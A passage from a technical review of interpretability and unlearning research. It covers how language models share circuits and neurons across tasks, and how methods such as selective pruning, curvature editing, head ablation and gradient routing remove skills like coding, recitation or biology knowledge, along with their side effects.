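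Cross-task faithfulness, by contrast, was higher within each group of tasks than between them. The median was 0.11 when a circuit for one language task was used for another and 0.14 among the other tasks, compared with 0.01 and 0.05 between the two groups. Clustering by these scores put all five language tasks together. The grouping was even clearer when the researchers repeated the analysis with whole components and with single dimensions of each component's output.

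The language tasks may share a few important connections, which affect faithfulness much more than they affect overlap. But a median faithfulness of 0.11 means that the circuit for one language task typically recovers only about a tenth of the behaviour on another, so these tasks hardly form a single unit.

### Parsing sentences and parsing formulas

Kisako and colleagues tested whether language and arithmetic use separate circuits by comparing two tasks with a similar structure. In "many students study", the first two words form a unit that then combines with the verb. In "6 + 2 * 5", "2 * 5" forms a unit that then combines with the 6. A model with a general subskill for finding such units might use the same circuit for both tasks.

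The researchers asked models for the first term to calculate in a formula and for the main word of the innermost phrase in a sentence. They kept the top 2.5% of connections for each task and ran each circuit on the other tasks. The table gives some cross-task faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B.

| Circuit left intact | Arithmetic in digits | Arithmetic in words | Formula parsing | Sentence parsing | Subject–verb agreement |
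|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.04 | −0.01 |
| Arithmetic in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Formula parsing | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| Sentence parsing | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.69 | −0.03 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.03 | 1.13 |

Neither parsing circuit is much use for the other parsing task, so there is no sign of a general parsing subskill. But the two arithmetic circuits work nearly as well on each other's task as on their own. The separation between arithmetic and grammar was broadly similar in the other four models, and in Qwen3-8B it also held at two other circuit sizes.

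In Qwen3-8B, the separation between arithmetic and subject–verb agreement is lopsided. The arithmetic circuits recover nothing on agreement, but the agreement circuit recovers 0.24 on arithmetic, two-fifths of what arithmetic's own circuit recovers. Grammar circuits may include general machinery that arithmetic also needs, while arithmetic circuits lack some connection that grammar requires.

Formula parsing doesn't group clearly with arithmetic either. The circuit for subject–verb agreement did almost as well on formula parsing as the circuit for arithmetic in digits, although the agreement circuit did worse when Kisako and colleagues scored the whole answer, such as "2 * 5", instead of just its first token. They suggest that models may not parse a formula step by step before calculating, and might instead work out several terms at once or rely on memorised shortcuts.

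### Units that respond to language

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, used a method from brain imaging to look for parts of a model that specialise in language. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then picked the units that responded much more strongly to the sentences. A unit here is one dimension of the residual stream after one layer, not an MLP neuron.

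They zeroed these units in 10 models and tested the models on three language benchmarks:

| Units zeroed | Average score, language units | Average score, random units |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73 | 73 |
| 0.125% | 61 | 73 |
| 1% | 45 | 71 |

In Gemma-2B, 0.125% is just 46 units, and losing them lowered the average score from 70 to 45.

These units clearly matter, but apparently not only for language. Several models without the top 1% of units produced gibberish when asked to continue "The quick brown fox". AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model in this state can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. Hanna and colleagues objected to an earlier version of this work, arguing that zeroing outlier units can ruin a model whatever those units do.

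Han and colleagues got a more selective result in an example with Qwen2.5-32B. They zeroed the top 5% of MLP neurons for language and asked the model how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. The model made grammatical errors but still correctly said that the heated band would pull back more weakly. When they zeroed its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences but got the physics wrong.

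The two methods compare different pairs of inputs, which may explain much of the contrast. One method compares a sentence with a string of made-up words, and almost everything a model does with meaningful text could differ between the two. The other compares inputs such as "key" and "keys", a much narrower difference in whether a noun is singular or plural.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also looked for units that specialise in reasoning or in understanding other people's beliefs, by contrasting hard sums with easy ones and stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised reasoning units in only three of ten models and social units in four. They used just ten stories of each kind, so they may have missed some social units.

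### Why components look shared and neurons look separate

These results seem to conflict with the finding that removing one task's heads and MLP blocks harms unrelated tasks about as much as it harms that task, but the experiments differ in several ways.

| Experiment | Parts in a circuit | Typical size | Replacement for ablated activity | Effect on unrelated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Subramani, components | Heads and MLP blocks | About 10% of components | Zero | About as much harm as to the task itself |
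| Li and Subramani, neurons | MLP neurons | Under 1% in Gemma 2 2B | Zero | Much less harm than to the task itself |
| Han and colleagues | MLP neurons | 0.1% | Activity on the other version of the prompt | 2.5% of accuracy lost between domains |
| Hanna and colleagues | Connections between components | 0.7–3% | Activity on a corrupted prompt, outside the circuit | Circuits seldom perform tasks in the other group |
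| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Dimensions of the residual stream | 0.125–1% | Zero | Models with 1% removed can't do tasks posed in words |

The size of the unit probably explains most of the conflict. In the smallest model that Han and colleagues studied, one task's 1,311 neurons average 33 per MLP block, out of 32,768. The neurons for all four domains are most common in the same middle-to-late layers, although language also has some in early layers. An arithmetic task and a social task would therefore use many of the same blocks but mostly different neurons, and removing one of those blocks would damage both tasks. Li and Subramani's experiment supports this explanation, because neurons were much more specific than components with the same models, tasks and type of ablation.

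The cutoff matters too. Han and colleagues tried four, measuring overlap in all six models and accuracy in Qwen2.5-32B only.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap within domains | Overlap between domains | Overlap expected by chance | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost between domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
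| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

The neurons that contribute most to a task are fairly specific to its domain, and those that contribute less are more widely shared. A search that keeps a tenth of a model will include much more of the shared part than one that keeps a thousandth. But the cutoff can't fully explain the sharing, since most of Li and Subramani's component circuits remained unspecific when they kept only 5% of components.

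The type of ablation doesn't seem to explain the separation between domains. Han and colleagues swapped in activity from the other version of a prompt, which could miss general work that a neuron does on both versions. To check, they repeated the experiment in Qwen2.5-32B with zero and mean ablation. Tasks in other domains lost only 0.6–0.7% of their accuracy, so the selected neurons don't seem to do much general work that other domains depend on.

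Damage within each domain also fell sharply:

| Domain | Activity from the other version | Mean ablation | Zero ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6% | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Formal | 32.9% | 8.0% | 6.2% |
| Physical | 14.9% | 1.8% | 3.7% |
| Social | 5.6% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

The large losses in the main experiment come partly from giving the neurons misleading information, and removing the same neurons does far less harm. To eliminate physical reasoning, a developer would need to remove many more neurons than the top 0.1% for one task, and larger removals are less selective.

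The choice of tasks partly explains why the two studies disagree about language. Han and colleagues used close counterparts of all five language tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study, and added three variants of agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "these". Those near-duplicates raise the average overlap among language tasks. The studies also used different models, so it's unclear whether the added tasks account for the whole difference. Language may separate more cleanly from other abilities in bigger models, but separation did not increase steadily with size among the six models Han and colleagues tested.

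Attention heads are the largest remaining gap. Most of Li and Subramani's component circuits in Llama and Qwen contained more heads than MLP blocks and still weren't specific to their tasks, so dividing MLP blocks into neurons can't fully explain their result. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) compared heads in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on three tasks: judging grammar, checking sums and checking word problems. They searched 20 times for a small set of heads that each task needs, then measured the overlap at different levels of consistency.

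When the researchers included heads that the search selected less consistently, grammar and arithmetic had an overlap of about 20%. The most consistently selected heads hardly overlapped between any of the tasks, even between sums and word problems. Heads may therefore resemble neurons, with the strongest ones specific to a task and the weaker ones shared. However, these results come from one model, and the selected heads varied from one search to the next. The researchers also measured whether a simple classifier could tell right from wrong examples using the model's internal activity, which is different from whether the model itself answers correctly.

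Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last token. Their results could therefore miss a subskill that operates earlier in the prompt and is shared by all four domains, such as working out which words belong together.

### One core or several

In these six models, interfering with one task's most important MLP neurons mostly harms tasks in the same domain. This is strong evidence against a single core of MLP neurons that every domain mainly relies on, because interfering with such a core should harm tasks in all domains. The result fits better with several pools of partly shared neurons. Improving the neurons that formal tasks share could make a model better at arithmetic, logic and code together, but would probably do little for its judgement of how someone feels.

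Han and colleagues suggest that training favours separate pools because predicting text often takes several kinds of reasoning at once. To follow a detective novel, a model may need to eliminate suspects, guess at motives and work out the path of a bullet. If the same neurons did all three, the computations could interfere, and learning one could disrupt what the model had learned about another. The toy models of superposition similarly placed features that often occur together at right angles when there was room. Han and colleagues didn't test whether interference causes this separation in language models.

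A shared core could still exist in parts of the model that the experiment measured poorly or not at all. Plausible candidates are attention heads that fetch and copy words, and the many neurons that contribute a little to each task. If these parts improve as models grow, they could raise abilities in every domain.

Abilities can also improve together without any shared parts, if bigger models have better neurons of every kind. The single factor behind benchmark scores came from comparing 156 models, while Han and colleagues compared tasks inside one model at a time. To learn whether shared neurons contribute to that factor, researchers would need to test whether pairs of tasks that share more neurons also have more strongly correlated scores across many models. De Varda and colleagues did something similar with 13 models for arithmetic in digits and words, but the studies of separate domains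 have not.

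## Removing a skill such as coding, mathematics or recall from a trained model

In most of the experiments so far, researchers damaged a model to find out which parts a task uses. Others have tried to remove one skill and keep everything else. They usually measure the result by the retain-forget trade-off, which is how much wanted performance the model loses for a given loss of unwanted performance. Removing coding from one older model moderately worsened its performance on ordinary text, but closely related skills were harder to separate. One edit aimed at memorised text also removed about a third of the model's mathematical ability.

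### Cutting the neurons that code uses most

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, introduced selective pruning, which permanently deletes neurons that are much more active on one kind of text than on another. It works like this:

1. Run the model on text that needs the unwanted skill (the forget set) and on text it should still handle (the retain set).
2. Score each neuron by its average activity, ignoring sign, on the two sets.
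3. Delete the 2% of neurons with the highest scores.
4. Recalculate the scores and repeat, because other neurons may have taken over from the deleted ones.

score = average activity on the forget set / (average activity on the retain set + ε)

The tiny number ε prevents division by zero. Suppose one neuron averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on ordinary text, while another averages 3.0 and 2.5. The first scores about 6 and the second about 1.2, so the method removes the first, even though the second is more active on code. This spares neurons that are active on both kinds of text. But activity isn't the same as importance, because a neuron that is rarely active on ordinary text may still be essential when it is.

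Pochinkov and Schoots tried to remove coding from several families of models. Their retain set was the Pile, a large collection of general text, without the part from the code-sharing site GitHub. In OPT-6.7B, a Meta model from 2022, accuracy at predicting the next token fell by about 80% on code and 20% on general text. A lighter cut reduced accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text, as one would expect if programming languages share subskills.

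They also compared the effects of pruning different units in the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model. The largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text was 65.6 points when they pruned MLP neurons, 37.6 when they pruned single dimensions inside attention heads, and 15.1 when they pruned whole heads. Li and Subramani later found a similar contrast between neurons and whole components.

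Selective pruning can also fail suddenly. To make Llama-2 produce fewer toxic comments, Pochinkov and Schoots removed 0.5% of its MLP neurons and 0.5% of the dimensions in its attention heads. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell only from 33.6% to 33.0%. After a second cut of the same size, the score fell to zero and the model wrote garbled text. Pochinkov and Schoots suspect that the second cut included a few neurons with unusually large activations.

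A less visible weakness of the coding experiment is that it tested the model's other abilities mainly by next-token accuracy on general text. Much of that accuracy comes from easy, common words. Pochinkov and Schoots repeated the test without the 50 most common tokens and with a looser standard for a correct prediction, and the pruning looked slightly more selective. But an average over general text can't show whether the 20% loss was spread evenly or fell mostly on a few abilities, such as arithmetic. Pochinkov and Schoots also leave open whether pruning removes a model's knowledge of programming or only its ability to handle text that looks like code.

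### Adjusting neurons or refusing to answer

Deleting a neuron removes everything it does. In *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, Li, Sun and Weng (2025) give the example of two neurons in a small Google model that responded strongly to both programming keywords and numbers. They propose two alternatives to deletion that leave the model's weights alone and change what happens when the model runs.

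Neuron Adjust changes the input to selected neurons, before the neuron's activation function:

1. Record the neuron's typical input, and how much it varies, on the skill to forget and on the skill to keep.
2. When the model runs, check which of the two skills the current input fits better.
3. If it fits the unwanted skill better, replace it, with a probability that rises with how much better it fits.

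new input = m(keep) − s(keep) × (input − m(forget)) / s(forget)

Here m is the average input for a skill and s is the standard deviation. Suppose a neuron's input averages 4 on maths, with a standard deviation of 1, and 1 on code, with a standard deviation of 0.5. During a maths problem the input is 5, one standard deviation above the maths average. To forget maths and keep code, the method replaces the 5 with 0.5, one standard deviation below the code average. The new value is ordinary for code but wrong for the maths problem.

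Key Space Detection records the average activity of each neuron in a layer when the model uses the unwanted skill, then draws a box around those averages, extending a set number of standard deviations either way for each neuron. If the layer's activity enters the box while the model is answering, the system stops and replaces the answer with a message that the query is not valid. In the last layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a box of 15 to 20 standard deviations contained the activity for nearly all the maths questions and none of the coding ones.

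Li and colleagues tested both methods on grade-school maths problems, short Python exercises and reading comprehension in seven languages. In most cases, Key Space Detection reduced the target skill by more than 80% and other skills by less than 10%. In Llama-3-70B, they used it to block maths and coding together:

| Test, Llama-3-70B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths | 47.5% | 8.1% |
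| Python exercises | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| Python exercises, stricter checks | 51.1% | 0.5% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

Key Space Detection has the cleanest figures of any method here, but it doesn't remove a skill. The circuits for maths and code remain in the model, and anyone who can run it without the filter can still use them. The MMLU result also suggests that the filter mostly recognises a style of question. MMLU includes several mathematics subjects, so a model that had lost its maths ability should probably have dropped by more than 0.1 points.

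Neuron Adjust does interfere with the computation, and its results were less selective. Adjusting more neurons removed more of the target skill with little effect on MMLU scores, but performance on the Python exercises also fell slightly. The method removed English, Spanish and Hindi comprehension fairly selectively. When the target was German, Chinese, Vietnamese or Arabic, comprehension of at least one other language also fell sharply. Li and colleagues suggest that the model uses shared neuron values for these languages. They ran each experiment three times and reported the best result, so a typical result would probably be worse.

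For comparison, they tried selective pruning on the same maths and coding tests. It could remove maths and keep code, but when they tried the reverse, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They suggest that the two skills share neurons, which fits the heavy sharing among formal tasks in the 46-task comparison. But nonsense is a much worse failure than bad arithmetic, and the choice of retain set may explain it just as well as shared neurons do. The retain set contained only maths problems, so a neuron essential to ordinary language could still get a high pruning score if it was much less active on maths than on code.

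Li and colleagues acknowledge that separating two skills that depend heavily on each other would need a finer analysis than theirs. They also don't guarantee that Neuron Adjust leaves untested abilities intact.

### Removing the weights that recitation uses

Both of these approaches start from examples of the unwanted skill. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead looked for weights that few texts use, on the theory that a model needs these to recite memorised passages.

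Loss curvature measures how sharply a model's error rises as its weights move in a given direction. A model that has memorised a passage depends on precise weights, so for that passage alone, some directions are very steep. But the steep directions differ from one passage to the next. Averaged over a large body of text, they look almost flat, while directions that many texts use remain fairly steep. Merullo and colleagues therefore deleted the directions that were flattest on average:

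1. Run the model on about 20 million tokens. For each weight matrix, find the main patterns in the activity that enters it and in the gradients at its output.
2. Split the matrix into pieces, each of which connects one input pattern to one output pattern.
3. Estimate each piece's curvature.
4. Keep the steepest pieces until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest.

curvature of a piece ≈ strength of its input pattern × strength of its output gradient pattern

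They applied this to three late MLP blocks of OLMo-2 7B, an open model. Its training data is public, so they could check what it had memorised. The edit doesn't require a list of memorised passages, but they used some memorised passages to choose the blocks.

Before the edit, the model could complete 99.9% of a set of memorised passages word for word. Afterwards it could complete 3.4%. On a separate set of historical quotations, the figure fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. A rival method that learned which weights to delete from a list of memorised passages did nearly as well on passages of that kind, at 6.0%, but left 60% of the quotations intact. On most other tests, the damage depended on how much the task relies on stored detail:

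| Ability | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Recall of rare facts declined most. Accuracy at naming a company's chief executive fell by 78%, while accuracy at naming a country's largest city hardly changed. This makes sense if the model recalls common facts using weights that it also uses for many other texts.

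The loss of arithmetic is more surprising, since a sum can be calculated rather than recalled. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues suggest that a model of this size may have memorised many sums, so that its arithmetic is partly recall, or that it may calculate them using precise directions that are rarely used for other text. They found that arithmetic activates the flat directions unusually strongly, as expected under both explanations.

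The second explanation fits the specialised features and neurons that Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama-3.1-8B seem to use for addition. Several tasks share these parts, but most text doesn't need them, so their average curvature could well be low. An edit that deletes whatever is rarely useful would then remove them along with the memorised passages, so recitation and arithmetic could both get worse even if they share no parts.

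Merullo and colleagues don't claim that the memories are gone for good, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

### Removing the heads that carry out deduction

The curvature edit had almost no effect on logical reasoning. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) studied this ability directly in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, looking for the attention heads that models use to reason from stated facts and rules. A typical problem lists facts such as "O is true" and rules such as "If O then U", then asks whether another letter is true. The model writes out its reasoning step by step.

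In each reasoning step, models were least certain when choosing a premise, deciding whether to add another, and choosing a rule. Nguyen and colleagues used patching to find the heads that matter for each decision, including earlier heads that read the relevant facts or rules from the prompt. They then zeroed the top heads for each decision, about 1% of the model's heads per group, and measured how many reasoning steps were still correct.

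| Heads removed | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a premise | 25.4% | 42.3% | 15.5% | 36.3% |
| Deciding when to stop adding premises | 1.2% | 32.6% | 6.2% | 60.5% |
| Choosing a rule | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 8.4% |
| All three groups | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |

On these artificial problems, the intact Llama model gets roughly 50% of steps right and Qwen3-8B roughly 65%. Removing all three groups therefore destroyed the skill, and removing the rule-choosing heads alone nearly did. Removing 3% of heads at random did much less harm. Targeted removal also cut accuracy to around chance or below on two established tests of deduction.

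Three of the four models kept writing in the right format about 90% of the time or more, so the ablation had not simply stopped them from producing text. Microsoft's Phi-4 also kept adding each new conclusion to its list of known facts, but the conclusions were wrong. Qwen3-4B kept the format only 9% of the time, so its heads must also do something more general.

Removing a single group of heads did about as little harm to MMLU scores as removing random heads in Qwen3-8B and phi-4, but clearly more in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, especially when it was the group for choosing rules. Removing all three groups hurt MMLU more than removing one did, but it hurt deduction far more than MMLU. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the reading heads in the remaining groups can partly compensate when only one is removed. They also warn that zero ablation itself may cause some of the damage.

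MMLU is a poor test of what these heads might do outside deduction, because it relies heavily on stored knowledge, while the reading heads fetch information from the prompt. In one example with an ordinary written prompt, phi-4 could no longer read the facts in the problem. If this is common, the ablation should also damage tasks such as summarising a document or answering questions about a passage. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test either, so it's unclear from their result whether the model lost only deduction or a wider ability to use what the prompt contains.

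### How an average can hide the damage

The scores Merullo and colleagues published for each subject and task show how much a broad test can miss about the effects of the curvature edit. The model's average on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks, fell only from 49.9% to 47.5%, so a developer who saw just that figure might conclude that the edit had done little harm.

| Task in BIG-Bench Hard | Before | After |
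|---|---|---|
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% |
| Following directions | 70.8% | 62.4% |
| Counting objects | 62.4% | 39.6% |
| Arithmetic in several steps | 29.2% | 11.6% |

The same thing happened on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The average fell by 2.6 points, while mathematics fell from 23.4% to 15.8% and computer science stayed at about 26%. The rival method preserved arithmetic much better, but its average also hid a large loss. Its BIG-Bench Hard average fell by 3.6 points, while its score for sorting words into alphabetical order fell from 13.6% to 0.4%.

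By this standard, the tests for selective pruning, skill unlearning and the deduction heads were too narrow to show that a skill was removed cleanly. The strongest evidence for clean removal comes from separating code from general text in OPT, and even there the damage to other abilities was substantial. Removing recitation did little damage to logic but also impaired arithmetic and recall of rare facts. Deduction collapsed without an equal collapse in general knowledge, which is good evidence of some selectivity but not of clean removal. Code and maths were the hardest pair to separate by deleting neurons, although the breakdown into nonsense makes it hard to tell how much of the difficulty came from shared subskills.

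### Predicting the damage from overlap

Developers can't test every ability after removing one, so it would help to know in advance which others are at risk. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested whether overlap between tasks predicts the damage from fine-tuning, which is further training on a particular task. They weren't trying to remove an ability, but most unlearning methods also use further training, so they could have similar side effects.

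The researchers used six datasets, two each for judging the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French. They matched each dataset with the four from the other kinds of task, which gave 24 ordered pairs. For each pair, they fine-tuned a model on the first task, measured how its performance on the second changed, and compared this change with how much the parts of the model used for the two tasks overlap. They did this with four models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

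Performance on the second task usually fell, and Li, Sen and their co-workers report that it fell further when the overlap was greater. The correlation is loose, however. In Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuning on film-review sentiment changed performance at translating software text by 92%, with an overlap of 30%. Fine-tuning on the translations changed performance on the film reviews by only 14%, despite a slightly higher overlap of 35%.

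The parts are also uncertain. The researchers scored connections with plain attribution patching, which can be inaccurate, and took the 400 highest for each task. Corrupting those connections reduced performance by 79–86%, but corrupting 400 random ones reduced it by 44–67%.

Tasks with high overlap didn't always damage each other, either. Fine-tuning the same Llama model on restaurant and other business reviews improved its performance on film reviews by 52%. The overlap between those two tasks was 40%, higher than for any of the 24 dissimilar pairs in that model. Training on one task may affect another through the parts they share, helping or harming it depending on whether the tasks need similar changes.

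To test for causation, the fine-tuning researchers froze the parts that two tasks share and trained the rest of the model on the first task. In all nine combinations of model and tasks that they report, the model did better on the second task than after ordinary fine-tuning, by between 2% and 84%. This is some evidence that changes to shared parts cause the damage. But they didn't compare this method with freezing an equal number of unshared parts, and freezing almost any part of a model limits how much training can change it.

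## Removing biology knowledge: a test that varies entanglement

Freezing the parts that two tasks share is only an indirect test of whether sharing causes collateral damage. A more direct test would remove the same unwanted knowledge, with the same method, from models that differ in how much internal structure that knowledge shares with the knowledge to be kept, and compare the results. Researchers call this degree of sharing entanglement.

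In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six models on the same text but varied how much they kept biology apart from other subjects. They then tried to remove biology from each model with three standard unlearning methods. For the same amount of forgetting, the most entangled model lost about four times as much other knowledge as the least entangled ones under two of the methods. Under the third, it lost about 1.3 times as much, and the error ranges overlapped.

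Earlier studies had varied the data or the method instead. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues had image classifiers forget different sets of 3,000 images. All the methods they tried did worse when the model represented those images much like the images it had to keep. But the sets contained different images, which could be harder to forget for other reasons. In language models, *TOFU* (2024) reports that other knowledge declined faster the closer it was to the forgotten data.

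### Training a model to keep biology apart

Wybitul and colleagues controlled entanglement with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), a training method from *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025). SGTM is a version of gradient routing, which was introduced in *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). In ordinary training, every example can change every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of those changes depending on the example's label, so the developer chooses which part of the model learns from which text.

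In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed what a model learned from the word "California" into a single dimension of the residual stream. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though they had not routed those words. They call this effect absorption. Once a part of the model starts to specialise, related text trains that part too, even if that text is unlabelled.

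SGTM reserves a small part of each layer for biology, in this case one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. It then treats three kinds of text differently:

| Text | During the forward run | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| All biology articles | The whole model runs | Only the reserved weights, because SGTM sets the gradients of all others to zero |
| A random 10% of other articles | SGTM sets the reserved weights, and so their activity, to zero | Only the unreserved weights |
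| The remaining 90% | The whole model runs | All weights |

Biology articles train only the reserved part of the model. The random 10% train the rest of the model to work without that part. The remaining articles can change any weight, so a medical article that contains some biology can still train the reserved part through absorption.

The original form of gradient routing blocks gradients as they flow back through the model's activations, which also alters what earlier layers learn. SGTM calculates all the gradients normally and then discards the unwanted ones. Shilov and colleagues found that this disrupted training less and let less of the knowledge targeted for removal into the rest of the model.

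### Six models with different degrees of entanglement

Each of the six models has 254 million parameters and was trained on English Wikipedia, which is about 3.7 billion tokens. An automatic classifier labelled the articles by topic, and biology made up about 3.7% of the tokens. Wybitul and colleagues treated medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment as the subjects closest to biology, and everything else as the knowledge to retain.

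The models used SGTM for the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training steps. If the researchers had scattered the SGTM steps through training, absorption would have separated biology considerably even at 20%. They never deleted the reserved part, and they didn't give the unlearning methods its location.

To measure the entanglement of two subjects, they did the following:

1. Sample 1,024 test passages from the two subjects.
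2. Average the model's final-layer activity over each passage and scale the result to length 1, so that each passage becomes a point.
3. Measure how well the two subjects' clouds of points separate.

One of their three measures was the Variance Entanglement Score, which comes from Zhao and colleagues:

entanglement = (spread of cloud A + spread of cloud B) / (average squared distance of the two clouds' centres from the overall centre)

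Spread is the average squared distance of a cloud's points from its own centre. If both spreads are 0.3 and the average squared distance between the centres and the overall centre is 0.1, the score is 6. If the centres move twice as far from the overall centre, the average squared distance rises to 0.4 and the score falls to 1.5. The other two measures, maximum mean discrepancy and the sliced Wasserstein distance, compare the clouds as whole distributions.

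Biology separated from the other subjects on all three measures as the share of SGTM increased. The largest change came between 40% and 60%, which divides the models into three that are more entangled and three that are less. The nearest subjects also moved away from the rest of the retained knowledge, though only a quarter to a third as far as biology did. SGTM had treated articles on the nearest subjects and the other retained articles alike, so they should have stayed together. Wybitul and colleagues suspect that absorption caused the shift, because the nearest subjects include biology that the classifier had not labelled.

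These scores measure how differently the model represents two kinds of text in its last layer. They don't count shared neurons or heads, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the circuits for the two subjects have little overlap.

### Three ways to remove biology

**Weighted Gradient Ascent** trains the model to predict retained text well and biology badly. It minimises:

error on retained text − λ × weighted error on biology text

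The number λ sets how strongly the method removes biology knowledge. The weights are larger for words that the model already predicts confidently, so the method acts most strongly on what the model has learned best.

**Weight Divergence Regularization** doesn't use biology text at all. It minimises:

error on retained text − λ × distance of the weights from their original values

The weights move as far as they can without harming predictions on retained text, and knowledge that this text doesn't protect tends to deteriorate.

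**Representation Misdirection for Unlearning** (RMU) changes the MLP weights in three layers. It pushes one layer's activity towards random directions on biology text and keeps it close to its original values on retained text.

Wybitul and colleagues ran each method five times at each of four to six settings and compared the best trade-offs each model achieved. The table compares the models at the point where loss on biology had risen by 0.4, so the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

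| Method | Damage to retained knowledge, most entangled model against the least entangled ones | Damage to medicine, chemistry and earth science |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | About 4 times as much | About 4 times as much |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | About 1.3 times as much, with overlapping errors | Same order, with overlapping errors |
| RMU | About 4 times as much | No clear order |

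The result is clearest for Weighted Gradient Ascent, where the six models split into the same two groups as on the entanglement measures. The one exception for RMU is the model with 20% SGTM, which did about as well as the least entangled models although it belongs to the more entangled group.

Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science than in the other subjects. The unlearning methods trained only on biology and retained text, so nothing protected these three. A developer who removes biology knowledge this way and checks only subjects distant from biology would underestimate the damage.

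The choice of method also mattered far more than entanglement. RMU did about a hundredth as much damage to retained knowledge as Weight Divergence Regularization, so a fourfold difference under RMU is still tiny. But RMU may do so little damage partly because it hides knowledge instead of deleting it, as some training did in the toy models of superposition. Shilov and colleagues measured how much further training on biology it took to restore the knowledge. A model treated with RMU needed only about a seventh as much as one from which they had deleted the reserved part.

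The experiment rules out differences in data and unlearning method, but Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that SGTM may change more than entanglement. It concentrates biology in a few weights, which could make biology easier to remove for reasons other than entanglement. It also seems to make the model worse at biology from the start. In Shilov and colleagues' version of the same set-up, even before they deleted anything, a model trained entirely with SGTM was only about as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computing power. Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's rise in loss from its own starting point, but a rise of 0.4 may not mean the same amount of lost knowledge in a model that knew less to begin with.

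The experiment also had only one trained model at each level of SGTM, and only the unlearning was repeated. The direction of the effect is fairly convincing because it appeared under three quite different methods, but the factor of four could easily differ in a larger model or for another subject.

### Deleting the reserved part

Shilov and colleagues designed SGTM for a simpler kind of removal, in which they set the reserved weights to zero after training. They compared this with data filtering, which leaves the unwanted articles out of the training text. A weak filter removed only biology articles, while a strict one also removed those on the three nearest subjects.

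They expressed the damage as a compute penalty. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model could reach the same loss with 38% less computing power.

| Method | Biology | Nearest subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM, reserved part deleted | 99% | 38% | 5% |
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |

Removing one head and 64 neurons per layer therefore left almost no measurable benefit from training on biology and slightly reduced general knowledge. The filters have negative penalties on general knowledge because each model was trained with the same total computing power, so the filtered models trained more on general articles.

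The penalty was much larger for the subjects nearest to biology. Even the weak filter made the model slightly worse at them, although it had removed none of their articles, so some of what a model learns from biology articles evidently helps with medicine or chemistry. Removing biology perfectly would presumably carry a penalty above 7%, because the weak filter leaves in whatever biology the medical articles contain. Some of SGTM's 38% penalty is thus probably unavoidable, but the experiment can't show how much. Removing articles on military history and warfare instead produced a similar pattern.

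This method also makes the model worse at biology before anything is deleted. The full model has an 85% penalty on biology, which is a problem for a developer who might want to offer it to trusted biologists and the reduced model to everyone else. In a looser version of SGTM, biology articles could also change some of the shared weights. That version's penalty on biology was 30% before deletion and 88% afterwards, so the full model was much more useful but the removal was less complete.

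All these figures come from loss on Wikipedia articles. The models were too small for meaningful scores on tests of dangerous knowledge, and a high loss on biology articles doesn't prove that a model can no longer answer questions about biology.

### How entangled ordinary models are

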